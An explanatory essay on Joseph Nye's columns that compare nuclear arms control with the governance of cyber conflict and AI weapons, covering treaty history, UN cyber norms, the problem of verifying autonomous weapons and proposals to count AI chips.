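# Joseph Nye's Project Syndicate essays on AI and the lessons of nuclear arms control

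## Nye, the nuclear record he drew on, and the essays in order

Joseph S. Nye, Jr. (1937–2025) was an American scholar of international relations at Harvard University, an official under two presidents, and a columnist for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. Governments spent the decades after 1945 learning, slowly and incompletely, to limit nuclear weapons. In several columns, Nye asked what that experience could teach them about newer technologies, first cyber conflict (hostile operations through computer networks) and later artificial intelligence.

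The comparison is part of the wider subject of arms control, which covers agreed limits on making, testing, deploying or using weapons, whether set by treaty or informally. Nye never published a full theory of how to govern AI, only scattered short newspaper pieces. The conclusions they support depend a good deal on which technology he was discussing in each and which part of the nuclear record he was using.

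### Career

Nye joined the Harvard faculty in 1964 and is best known for the idea of "soft power", a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction rather than force or payment. His first government post is more relevant to the nuclear comparison. From 1977 to 1979 he ran President Jimmy Carter's policy on nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. His title was Deputy Under Secretary of State for Security Assistance, Science and Technology, according to the author's note to Nye's *Perspectives for a China Strategy* (2020), though some short biographies omit "Deputy".

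Much of the job concerned plutonium. Uranium fuel in a reactor turns partly into plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract for new fuel or for bombs. Carter wanted countries to give up this extraction, known as reprocessing. In a Project Syndicate interview, which Exclusive.kz reposted as *Joseph S. Nye, Jr*, Nye later explained that he met resistance because people in the early 1970s feared oil shortages and believed the world had too little uranium for all the reactors it would need. Reprocessing therefore looked like a sensible way to save uranium.

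Nye chaired the National Intelligence Council, which combines the assessments of the US intelligence agencies, under President Clinton in 1993 and 1994. He then served as Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs, and was dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government from 1995 to 2004. In the Rhodes Trust's October 2024 oral history, *Joseph Nye*, he said that there were no computers when he was born, that nuclear weapons arrived when he was eight, and that he had tried to spend some of his career understanding both. He concluded from the Carter years that an official cannot do the work alone and has to attract other people to a direction.

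Nye wrote about nuclear policy as someone who had worked on it. He came to AI later, as the reviewer of a book about it and as co-chair of the Aspen Strategy Group, a US forum of former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists that devoted its summer 2024 meeting to AI.

### The nuclear chronology

Nye's columns draw on events from 1946 to 1978. He gave the longest account of them in *Controlling Cyber Conflict*, which Project Syndicate published in August 2017. It begins with the Baruch Plan, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. In this 1946 plan the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that a United Nations authority take control of nuclear energy everywhere. The plan let the United States keep its weapons until the controls were working but required the Soviet Union to stop before it had built any. The Soviet Union rejected it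 because, as Nye put it, accepting would have locked the country into technological inferiority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later.

Nye's next date is October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two governments came close to war before Moscow agreed to withdraw them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new warheads. But each side could detect a forbidden test from a distance, so neither had to admit inspectors. Nye called the treaty the first arms control agreement of the nuclear era. Strictly speaking, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, though neither side wanted to put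 weapons there.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and the other parties pledged not to develop nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna visit civilian nuclear programmes to confirm that they stay civilian. Checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it is called verification. In his last nuclear column, which The Jordan Times printed as *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, Nye noted that President Kennedy had expected around 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, but there were nine in 2025. Nye attributed the difference to steps that governments had taken.

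At a 1972 summit in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* recounts. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The two sides limited defences because if neither country can shield itself, each remains open to retaliation and neither gains by striking first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China* (2024) describes the accords of the early 1970s as having codified parity and mutual deterrence based on vulnerability.

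In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union reached a more modest agreement, on Incidents at Sea. Their warships had been shadowing and harassing one another, and the two navies accepted rules of conduct to keep a collision or mock attack from escalating. Although the agreement reduced neither side's arsenal and was not specifically about nuclear weapons, it interested Nye (2021), in *What Did Biden Achieve in Geneva?*, because two hostile governments had restrained their behaviour without settling their ideological quarrel.

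Only the last step came during Nye's own time in office. In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of the leading exporters of nuclear technology, adopted common guidelines to withhold the most sensitive facilities and know-how. This is supplier restraint, an agreement among the few sellers of a dangerous technology not to export its most dangerous parts. Together with the 1968 treaty, the inspections and the norms that grew up around them (shared expectations about how states should behave), it makes up what Nye called the non-proliferation regime.

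None of these columns covers the whole sequence. When Nye wrote about cyber conflict, he drew mainly on dealings between Washington and Moscow, from the Baruch Plan to SALT and Incidents at Sea. In his July 2024 column on AI, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Artificial intelligence and national security*, he named only the 1968 treaty, the inspections and the supplier agreement of 1978. These are non-proliferation measures, by which countries with a capability, rivals included, try to keep it from spreading to others. SALT was a bargain between two rivals over weapons that both already had in quantity, and Nye never offered it, or any other US–Soviet arms treaty, as a model for AI.

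### The columns and their dates

Because Project Syndicate sells to many newspapers, the same column appears under several titles and dates. Nye's 2024 column on AI, for example, is titled *AI and National Security* and dated 31 July 2024 in Project Syndicate's own list, *Joseph S. Nye, Jr*. Arab News ran it as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, and the website China-US Focus, in its *Commentaries by Joseph S. Nye*, dates it 5 August. The Aspen Strategy Group then put it first in a collection, *Intelligent Defense*. That collection also includes *The National Insecurity of AI* by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, dated 16 October 2024, so a reader who finds Nye's column there could easily think it was written in the autumn.

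The retitling also makes it harder to see how early the nuclear comparison began. In May 2015, Nye wrote in *International Norms in Cyberspace* that international nuclear norms had taken two decades to develop. The Huffington Post ran that column as *Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?*, which could be mistaken for a different article. Nye repeated the two-decade figure in 2017 and again in *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* in March 2018. *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia*, from March 2019, is also about cyber conflict, and Arab News changed its title too.

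AI also appears in several columns on other subjects. *Our Infant Information Revolution*, which Harvard's Belfer Center lists as a Project Syndicate column of 15 June 2018, is about soft power when information is abundant and attention is scarce. Nye turns to AI only in the closing paragraph, where he says that it is accelerating these changes, that robotic messages are often hard to detect, and that it remains to be seen whether anyone can fully automate credibility. He does not draw a nuclear parallel or propose any controls.

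*The Other Global Power Shift*, from August 2020, comes a little closer. Nye argued that technology was moving power away from states, towards companies, hackers, terrorists and social movements, and that rivalry with China should not distract Washington from this shift. Australia's The Strategist reprinted the piece as *Technology is driving another global power shift*. Nye quoted Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who had listed four things that other countries might release by accident: pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation. Danzig wanted shared reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. The pairing of AI with a nuclear hazard is Danzig's, and it concerns accidents that cross borders rather than arms races or the spread of weapons.

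Two later columns mention AI just as briefly. In an August 2022 column, which The Strategist ran as *America's China challenge*, Nye named AI once, as a field in which China meant to outpace America by 2030. In *US-China cooperation remains possible*, from May 2024, he reported on unofficial talks in Beijing. AI was the fourth of seven topics at the talks, and Nye gave it one paragraph. A retired Chinese general told the group that arms control for AI was unlikely, but that the two sides could work towards a common understanding of concepts, doctrine and what it means to keep humans in control. Nuclear weapons were a separate item on the agenda, and Nye did not connect them to AI.

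No 2023 or 2025 summary of the Nye columns that China-US Focus reprinted mentions AI, either in the list above or in an earlier one, *Joseph S. Nye*. A third column devoted to AI is therefore unlikely. But the summaries give only the opening lines, and the site reprinted only some of Nye's columns, so he may have mentioned AI briefly in others.

The remaining entries in the table are only about nuclear weapons: *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation?* (2022), *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* (2024), *The Non-Proliferation Problem* (2024) and the 2025 column. They are included because they show what Nye thought the nuclear record had proved. *Our AI Odyssey* (November 2021) is the book review in which he first discussed controlling AI at length. Dates are when Project Syndicate published each piece, with only the month given where the day is uncertain.

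| Column | Date | Technology | Use of the nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Norms in Cyberspace* | May 2015 | Cyber | Nuclear norms took two decades |
| *Controlling Cyber Conflict* | August 2017 | Cyber | Chronology from the Baruch Plan to SALT, as a guide to the pace of cooperation |
| *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* | 8 March 2018 | Cyber | Two decades again, in brief |
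| *Our Infant Information Revolution* | 15 June 2018 | Information technology; AI in passing | None |
| *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia* | March 2019 | Cyber | Arms control treaties problematic for code; diplomacy still possible |
| *The Other Global Power Shift* | August 2020 | Transnational threats; AI in a quotation | None, beyond radiation in Danzig's list |
| *What Did Biden Achieve in Geneva?* | 7 July 2021 | Cyber | Incidents at Sea (1972) as a model for rules of the road |
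| *Our AI Odyssey* | 26 November 2021 | AI | Contrast: AI weapons are harder to verify |
| *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation?* | 6 July 2022 | Nuclear | Nuclear policy only |
| *America's China Challenge* | August 2022 | US–China rivalry; AI named once | None |
| *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* | March 2024 | Nuclear | The 1970s as a guide to present nuclear fears |
| *US-China Cooperation Remains Possible* | May 2024 | Seven topics, AI among them | None |
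| *The Non-Proliferation Problem* | 9 July 2024 | Nuclear | Carter's record as evidence that governments can slow proliferation |
| *AI and National Security* | 31 July 2024 | AI | Non-proliferation as a precedent |
| *Will We See More Nuclear Proliferation?* | About 1 May 2025 | Nuclear | Defence of the regime; no mention of AI |

Only two of these fifteen columns discuss the control of AI at any length, and they were published thirty-two months apart. Project Syndicate had published 263 commentaries by Nye by the end of October 2024, so AI was never one of his main themes there. His memoir, *A Life in the American Century*, came out in 2024, and he revisited his work for Carter in columns that March and on 9 July. Three weeks later came the second AI column, in which he chose non-proliferation as the precedent. The memoir may have influenced that choice as much as any close comparison of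 AI and nuclear technology.

Most of Nye's reasoning from nuclear history is in the five cyber columns, where he set out the chronology and claimed that states needed about two decades to reach their first agreements. He did not repeat that claim in either AI column, so anyone who cites him for the view that rules for AI will take twenty years is extending an argument he made about cyber conflict.

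## 2017 to 2021: slow learning, from nuclear weapons to cyber conflict

Nye had worked out the theory behind his cyber columns thirty years before he wrote the main ones. Scholars of the Cold War mostly explained US–Soviet relations by power alone, an approach known as Realism. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) kept that explanation but thought it incomplete. He argued that governments could learn, and that rules could take hold in parts of the rivalry even though no set of rules governed the whole. He found different degrees of learning in five parts of the nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of the deterrent forces.

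In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) applied the theory to computer networks. Learning between states, in his sense, happens when new knowledge gradually changes how governments see their national interests and so leads them to new policies. The superpowers did much of this learning separately. Khrushchev recalled that after he learned the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that his country could never use the weapons. Churchill said in 1955 that the hydrogen bomb had overturned the foundation of human affairs. Washington and Moscow also separately came to recognize the dangers of false alarms, of exporting nuclear technology and of an unlimited arms race, and treaties followed later.

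Governments also did not learn all at once. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US nuclear bombers, told a civilian adviser that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack. The adviser objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his policy.

In 2011, Nye judged that strategic thinking about cyber conflict was at a point equivalent to about 1960 in the nuclear era, but that its concepts were closer to those of 1950. In other words, some fifteen years into the problem, analysts understood attack, defence, deterrence and escalation about as well as nuclear strategists had after five. His 2017 and 2018 columns repeated the comparison of timelines but omitted the judgment that cyber thinking had developed more slowly.

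### The two-decade argument

Nye made the argument in his August 2017 column, which ran in Australia as The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017), and repeated it more briefly in March 2018. He granted that cyber and nuclear technologies are vastly different, but compared how societies learn to cope with disruptive technologies. After 1945, states took about two decades to reach their first cooperative nuclear agreements. The internet originated in the 1970s, but Nye dated the cyber problem from the late 1990s, when so many people went online that economies and armed forces came to depend on the network. By that dating, states had been dealing with the cyber problem for about two decades, roughly as long as the first nuclear agreements had taken. Talks at the United Nations had broken down in the summer of 2017, and Nye concluded that their failure need not end the process.

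The intervals are roughly similar. The test ban of 1963 came 18 years after 1945, and 1998 to 2018 is 20 years. A UN group of experts produced its main set of cyber norms in 2015, 17 years after 1998. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. Except for the last, the years in the table below are ones Nye mentioned in 2011 as stages in the growth of the internet. The right-hand column adds the 18 years that the nuclear powers took to reach the test ban.

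| Possible start of the cyber problem | Year | Eighteen years later |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, the military forerunner of the internet | 1969 | 1987 |
| Domain name system and first viruses | 1983 | 2001 |
| Invention of the World Wide Web | 1989 | 2007 |
| Widely available web browsers | Mid-1990s | About 2013 |
| Mass dependence on the internet (Nye's choice in 2017 and 2018) | About 1998 | About 2016 |

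There is a good case for the last row. Nye noted in the 2018 column that only 36 million people, about 1% of the world's population, used the internet in 1996, compared with 3.7 billion by the start of 2017. A network that hardly anyone depends on is not much of a security problem. But he dated the nuclear era differently, from the first use of the weapon rather than from when societies became exposed to it. In 2011 he had compared the explosive growth of the Web to the arrival of the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. If the late 1990s correspond to the early 1950s, the nuclear interval before the first treaty shrinks to about a decade, and cyber cooperation was late by 2017.

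Nye also changed the date he counted from. In 2011 he counted from the Web, then "only two decades old", and asked whether cyber security was approaching the point at which nuclear cooperation had begun. In *Why we need global rules to prevent cyber war*, Nye (2015) thought that cyber vulnerability was nearing the two-decade point. In 2017 and 2018 he treated that point as reached. Each statement is defensible on its own, but over seven years he kept placing the moment for agreement at about the present.

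The end of the interval is just as loosely defined. The non-proliferation treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and SALT I 27 years after. The 1963 agreement was a binding treaty, whereas the 2015 norms were voluntary. If any cooperative agreement counts, the cyber interval could end in 2001 with the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, only three years after Nye's preferred start. He presumably left the convention out because it deals with criminals rather than conflict between states, but he described the non-proliferation treaty as an agreement about third parties too.

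The rule also rests on one case, and norms for other weapons took different amounts of time to develop. In *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, the working paper behind that year's column, Nye (2017) noted that states banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925, seven years after the First World War ended, but did not ban possession until much later. He also wrote that nobody has a measure for how long norms take to develop, that there is "no guarantee of a cycle at all", and that norms can go backwards if relations between states turn bitter. The column included none of this. The rule is useful as a warning against giving up on cyber norms too soon, but not as a forecast.

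### Learning or fright

The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by less than a year, and Nye's chronology puts the two side by side. If fear from the crisis produced the treaty, the 18 years it took depended on when Khrushchev chose to send missiles to Cuba, and they don't provide a timetable for another technology.

Nye called learning "lumpy and discontinuous" and observed that large organisations often learn from crises. Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew lessons about cooperation from the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, and shortly afterwards Kennedy gave the speech at American University that opened the way to the test ban talks of 1963. Governments could also learn from repeated dealings. Each side may gain by cheating in a single encounter, but if they expect to keep meeting, cooperation can benefit them more over time, and early steps make later ones easier.

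Some of the learning behind the treaty predated the crisis. The Harvard scholar Steven Miller, in *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017), recounts how fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and caused alarm around the world. The nuclear powers had been negotiating about tests since 1958. Nye thought the 1963 agreement could be considered largely an environmental treaty. Weil (2011), in *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's turn to arms control, weighs learning against other possible explanations: the balance of nuclear forces, the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, and Soviet domestic politics.

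Most likely, a decade of worry about fallout and testing shaped what the treaty covered, and the Cuban missile crisis strongly influenced when the two leaders signed it. That is a problem for the two-decade argument, which is about timing. Nye wrote in 2011 that there had been no major cyber crisis, and in 2021 that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" had still not happened. If governments need a crisis like the one in Cuba before they will bind themselves, we can learn very little from the number of years since 1998.

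### The 2018 obstacles

The March 2018 column contains Nye's fullest list of reasons why rules for cyberspace are hard to make. The internet consists of many networks, most of them privately owned, so companies and other non-state actors matter a great deal. Nye wrote that the tools of cyber conflict have both civilian and military uses and are fast, cheap and often deniable. Verification and attribution (working out who carried out an attack) are difficult, and barriers to entry are low. The network crosses borders, but its equipment and the people who run it fall under different national jurisdictions. Major states also disagree, with Russia and China stressing sovereign control while many democracies press for a more open internet.

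All of this is about cyber tools. The column mentions machine learning once, among the developments that would multiply internet connections and therefore targets. Nye did not apply the list to AI.

Most of the items reflect contrasts with nuclear weapons that Nye had drawn earlier. In 2011 he wrote that a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas hostile code can sit unnoticed in a power grid for a long time and be hard to trace afterwards. About 90% of US military telephone and internet traffic travelled over civilian networks. A nuclear attack might leave 30 minutes for a decision, compared with 300 milliseconds for a cyber attack. He later qualified his point about barriers to entry, telling an interviewer in CyberWire's *Establishing international norms in cyberspace* that anyone can buy a ransomware kit, but an operation like Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges,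 takes a major investment in technology and people. The most dangerous tools were therefore still mainly in the hands of a few states, which makes negotiation somewhat easier.

### Rules of the road

Nye did not think a comprehensive treaty could overcome these obstacles. In a March 2019 essay for Project Syndicate, he wrote that the difference between a weapon and an ordinary program may be a single line of code, or just the user's intention. Inspectors could not verify a stockpile of such programs, and even if they could, its owner could quickly make another. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated nuclear agreements with Moscow, spoke about arms control at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference that February. According to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, he said that arms control needs shared information and inspection, and that such transparency would be very hard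 to establish in the digital world.

To get around this problem, Nye proposed restricting targets instead of weapons. States could keep whatever code they liked but would agree not to use it against hospitals or power grids in peacetime. Observers can see that a grid has gone down without counting programs, although proving who did it remains hard. Nye also wanted "rough rules of the road," modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. In the 2019 column he applied the idea to elections. The United States and Russia could each declare what they would refrain from doing in the other's politics, without agreeing on precise definitions, and consult regularly when something went wrong. These limits would rule out covert manipulation of social media and the dumping of hacked emails but still allow open propaganda, such as Russia's RT television network.

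He returned to the model in a July 2021 column, which appeared in Arab News as *Cyber showdown* (2021), after President Biden met President Putin in Geneva. Biden had handed Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. Nye proposed that the two countries might also limit the extent of their cyber spying, though a ban would not be credible. He reported critics' fear that a list of protected targets might imply that attacks on anything else were acceptable. They preferred a warning about the amount of damage, much as a neighbour tells the host of a loud party that he will call the police if the noise becomes intolerable. Nye also wanted the rules backed by threats of retaliation, including freezing oligarchs' money or releasing embarrassing information about them.

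The naval comparison had support in Moscow. Putin had called for an agreement on preventing incidents "in the information space" and likened it to the 1972 accord, according to *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace*, a summary from the University of Maryland. But the comparison makes the prospects for such an agreement look better than they are. Two navies that nearly collide both know at once what happened and whose ships were involved, whereas in cyberspace the victim may not notice for months, and the culprit may be a criminal gang that its government can disown. Nye proposed requiring states to identify and restrain the private groups acting for them, but deniability makes much of that difficult.

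In 2018 Nye recommended using several forums at once rather than relying on any one negotiation. His favourite example was the 2015 agreement between China and the United States not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which the G20 group of large economies later took up. He also suggested that like-minded states could adopt a rule first and let others join later, and that companies and insurers could lead on standards for household devices.

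Miller was much more doubtful about the nuclear analogy than Nye, but he reached similar recommendations. He thought the two technologies had followed different paths and timelines, since nuclear technology began as a government weapon and cyber technology spread mainly through civilian markets. He thought Cold War arms control would not transfer, because cyberspace has too many actors, too few things to count and too little that anyone can verify. He considered non-proliferation a "nonstarter", as the technology had already spread and there was no scarce material to withhold. That left crisis communication, confidence-building measures and agreements between particular groups of states. Miller's route to these measures suggests that Nye's recommendations depend less on the nuclear history than his columns imply.

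### What happened at the United Nations

Russia proposed a UN treaty against information weapons in 1998 (Nye's 2017 column gives the year as 1999). The United States saw it as unverifiable and as an attempt to limit American capabilities. The two countries and 13 others settled for a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2004. Its 2015 report introduced 11 voluntary norms. In Nye's view, the most important were that states should help other states on request, not attack civilian infrastructure, not interfere with the emergency teams that respond to cyber attacks, and not let others use their territory for wrongful acts.

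Two years later the next group could not agree on a report. Western governments wanted it to spell out how the laws of armed conflict, including the right of self-defence, apply in cyberspace, but China, Russia and their allies were reluctant. The Strategist column also blamed worsening US–Russian relations and the group's growth from 15 members to an unwieldy 25. Nye was right to advise against treating the failure as final. In 2021 a new working group open to all states reaffirmed the norms, and another expert group added detail to them.

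In July 2025, a second open working group finished by agreeing to make the process permanent through a standing body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes creating it by consensus as a real achievement at a bad time for multilateral diplomacy, but finds that the old dispute between supporters of voluntary norms and supporters of a binding treaty continues. Any state can block a decision because decisions need consensus. States also vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, including some that run the networks under discussion, although Nye argues that private owners are central to the problem.

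Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes how delegates spent much of the organisational meeting in March 2026 on who would appoint the leaders of two working groups. The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. In July the Russian delegation was still pressing for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

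Nye correctly predicted that cyber norms would evolve slowly instead of being set by a treaty. The nuclear timetable has been a less accurate guide, because cyber agreements have come more slowly. Within eleven years of the test ban, the superpowers had added the non-proliferation treaty, SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Incidents at Sea agreement. States agreed on 11 voluntary cyber norms in 2015, and in the eleven years since, they have added a permanent forum and more guidance on those norms.

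### Whether broken norms still matter

Sceptics have a stronger complaint than slowness. They argue that governments sign cyber norms because they give up nothing by doing so. Nye himself gave their best example in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Cyber Anarchy*. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed the 11 norms, which Russia had helped to draft. That same month Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and left about 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. According to private security companies, China kept its promise to the United States about commercial hacking for only about a year.

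Nye replied that violations can weaken a norm if nobody responds to them, but do not make it irrelevant. A norm lets other states hold the violator to account, gives their response legitimacy and helps them recruit allies. The need to coordinate, fear of unintended consequences, concern for reputation and domestic pressure also give states reasons to comply. Nye cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which has hardly any means of verification and which the Soviet Union violated. Even so, a country that wants biological weapons must now develop them in secret and risk widespread condemnation.

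The evidence for restraint in cyber conflict is thinner. States have mostly left the internet's address system alone, but they all rely on it and might have spared it without any norm. In 2019 Nye attributed the absence of attacks on the US electricity system to deterrence. His evidence of violations is a handful of prominent cases, which don't show how often states comply.

His reply does at least provide a test of the norm, which is whether anyone invokes it after a breach. The Ukrainian blackout was an early chance to do so, but Nye observed in 2017 that governments had not flagged or debated the attack as a possible violation of the 2015 report. He added that Russia could have argued that a peacetime norm did not cover its conflict with Ukraine. Biden did invoke the norms in Geneva, where he told Putin that the United States would respond in kind if Russia violated "these basic norms".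 He was using them as grounds for a threat, as Nye had said was possible. Six months later, Nye still found it unclear how far the warning had worked.

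## November 2021: why AI weapons are harder to limit than nuclear ones

Four months after his column on the Geneva summit, Nye turned to AI. On 26 November 2021 Project Syndicate published *Our AI Odyssey*, his review of *The Age of AI* by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Nye draws on nuclear history much less in the review than in his cyber columns, and only to contrast weapons that inspectors can count with weapons that they can't.

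Most of the review is about AI in general rather than weapons. Nye explained how programs learn from experience and retold some of the book's examples, including AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in four hours and then beat the strongest existing chess program, and halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI's help. He had tried GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and in under a minute it produced a plausible false news story about him. He worried about what such tools would do to elections. He called artificial general intelligence, meaning software capable of any intellectual task, a "bogeyman" and thought that existing systems already caused enough problems. He considered the United States and China the leading AI powers, with China ahead in quantity of data and the United States perhaps ahead in chips and algorithms.

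### The argument of the review

The arms control passage begins with speed. When learning systems fight each other, people may be unable to predict the result, and a society that depends on networks has too many points of attack for human operators to defend. Weapons that pick their own targets leave less time for anyone to intervene. A government that expects to have no time to respond has a reason to strike first or escalate early. Nye thought these risks should push governments towards consultations and arms control agreements, though he admitted nobody yet knew what arms control for AI would look like.

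The same risks could just as easily push governments away from negotiating. If a few seconds may decide a war, a government that distrusts its rival may automate faster, and the rival will then feel it has to do the same.

Nye doubted that AI weapons could be limited as nuclear ones had been, mainly because limits on them would be harder to verify. He wrote that nuclear and conventional weapons are "large, visible, clunky, and countable". He thought that swarms of drones or torpedoes run by AI would be harder to check, and their algorithms hardest of all. He also expected general limits on AI to fail because it has both civilian and military uses and civilian life increasingly depends on it.

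Nuclear technology is also dual use, so dual use alone cannot explain why AI weapons are harder to limit. Nye had spent two years working on the nuclear problem under Carter. Civilian nuclear fuel can become bomb material at only a few steps, chiefly enrichment and reprocessing, so governments could concentrate their controls there. Software that lets a camera follow a moving object has no such step. It works equally well on a film crew's drone and on one that carries explosives.

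Nye therefore suggested a narrower limit, on military targeting, and said that automation should be kept well away from nuclear weapons. He also considered a possible UN treaty banning autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. He asked whether all countries would agree to it, how anyone would verify compliance, and whether weapons that learn would evolve in ways that evade the limits.

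Nye did not answer them. He complained that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had offered too few solutions to the problem of controlling AI at home and abroad, though they had recommended testing, professional certification, auditing and a national commission. Nye himself added the two limits above and said that riskier uses, such as driving cars, need stricter oversight than entertainment apps. He proposed no forum or draft rule, and did not apply the methods from his cyber columns, such as declaring certain targets off limits. A book review leaves little room for such proposals, but his 2024 column on AI has no detailed plan for autonomous weapons either.

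### What an inspector can see

The difference between the two kinds of weapon is clearest in how they can be inspected. A missile silo is a concrete shaft that takes months to build, and a satellite can photograph it. The SALT I freeze on launchers was workable partly because each side could count the other's from orbit. Later US–Russian treaties also let inspectors visit bases, choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The inspectors could then compare their count with the number the owner had declared. The count was likely to stay correct for a while, since adding warheads to missiles takes crews and heavy equipment.

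Suppose the same inspector has to find out whether a drone can attack without a person's approval. The inspector can see the airframe, camera, radio and explosive charge, but cannot tell from them whether the drone needs approval. A drone that cannot receive a signal after launch cannot wait for approval, but if it has a radio, its software determines whether it waits.

The Pentagon's definitions draw a fine line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone sent to find any tank of a particular model is autonomous, because a model doesn't count as a specific group. Some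 homing missiles count as semi-autonomous only because their crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

To be confident, the inspector would need to read the drone's software, see that it did not attack without approval, and learn what orders and training its operators had received. The owner would have strong reasons to refuse, because an enemy could use the software to learn how to deceive or jam the drone. Even full access would cover only the inspected drone, and the owner could load a different program into all the others soon afterward. Nye had made a similar point about cyber weapons in 2019, and it applies almost as strongly to drones.

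Nye also asks about weapons that learn, which would be even harder to limit. Under a Pentagon rule for its own weapons, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, any change to how a system operates, for example through machine learning, means the system must be tested again. That can work inside one military, which controls both the updates and the test ranges, but a foreign inspector would need to come back after every update. The owner is more likely to get around a limit by deliberately changing the software than by relying on the weapon to evolve by itself.

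### Counting chips instead

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements have mostly looked for something else to count. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre, and Nye's four adjectives describe a data centre quite well.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking how developers train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they held in memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the record accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues described six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside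 the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

If the tools work, an inspector could find out whether a country had trained a model with more computation than it had agreed to, or was running an unapproved model across a large data centre. Such inspections would answer Nye's second question for the most powerful general models, and he did not foresee them in 2021.

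Counting chips hardly helps to limit a drone that recognises tanks. Baker and colleagues studied only work that uses thousands of high-end chips, whereas the drone's program takes far less computation to train and can run on a small processor inside the weapon. Counting chips also cannot show what a model is for, or where copies of it have gone after training. And because better algorithms get the same performance from less computation, a fixed limit on computation becomes less effective over time.

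Cold War negotiators accepted a similar compromise. SALT I left out warheads, which satellites could not count. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. Nuclear weapons were countable partly because negotiators chose to limit the parts they could count. Limiting chips may be the right choice for AI for the same reason, provided governments remember that the danger can still grow in areas the limits don't cover.

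### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Nye returned to autonomous weapons in July 2024, by which time he thought they posed "a particularly serious threat", according to the text in the Oman Observer. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, but Nye pointed out that some situations, such as defence against incoming missiles, leave no time for this. He therefore wanted humans "on the loop", tightly defining in the code what a weapon can and cannot do. His example was Ukraine, where Russian jamming had cut the link between operators and their devices, so the Ukrainians had to program the devices to make the final decision about when to fire.

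"On the loop" usually has a more demanding meaning, that a person watches the weapon and can stop it. The jammed drone is a poor example because its operator cannot reach it to stop it. The only limits left are those someone wrote into the software beforehand. Those limits may be quite good, but Nye did not connect this reliance on software with his own point in 2021 that software was the most elusive part of the weapon.

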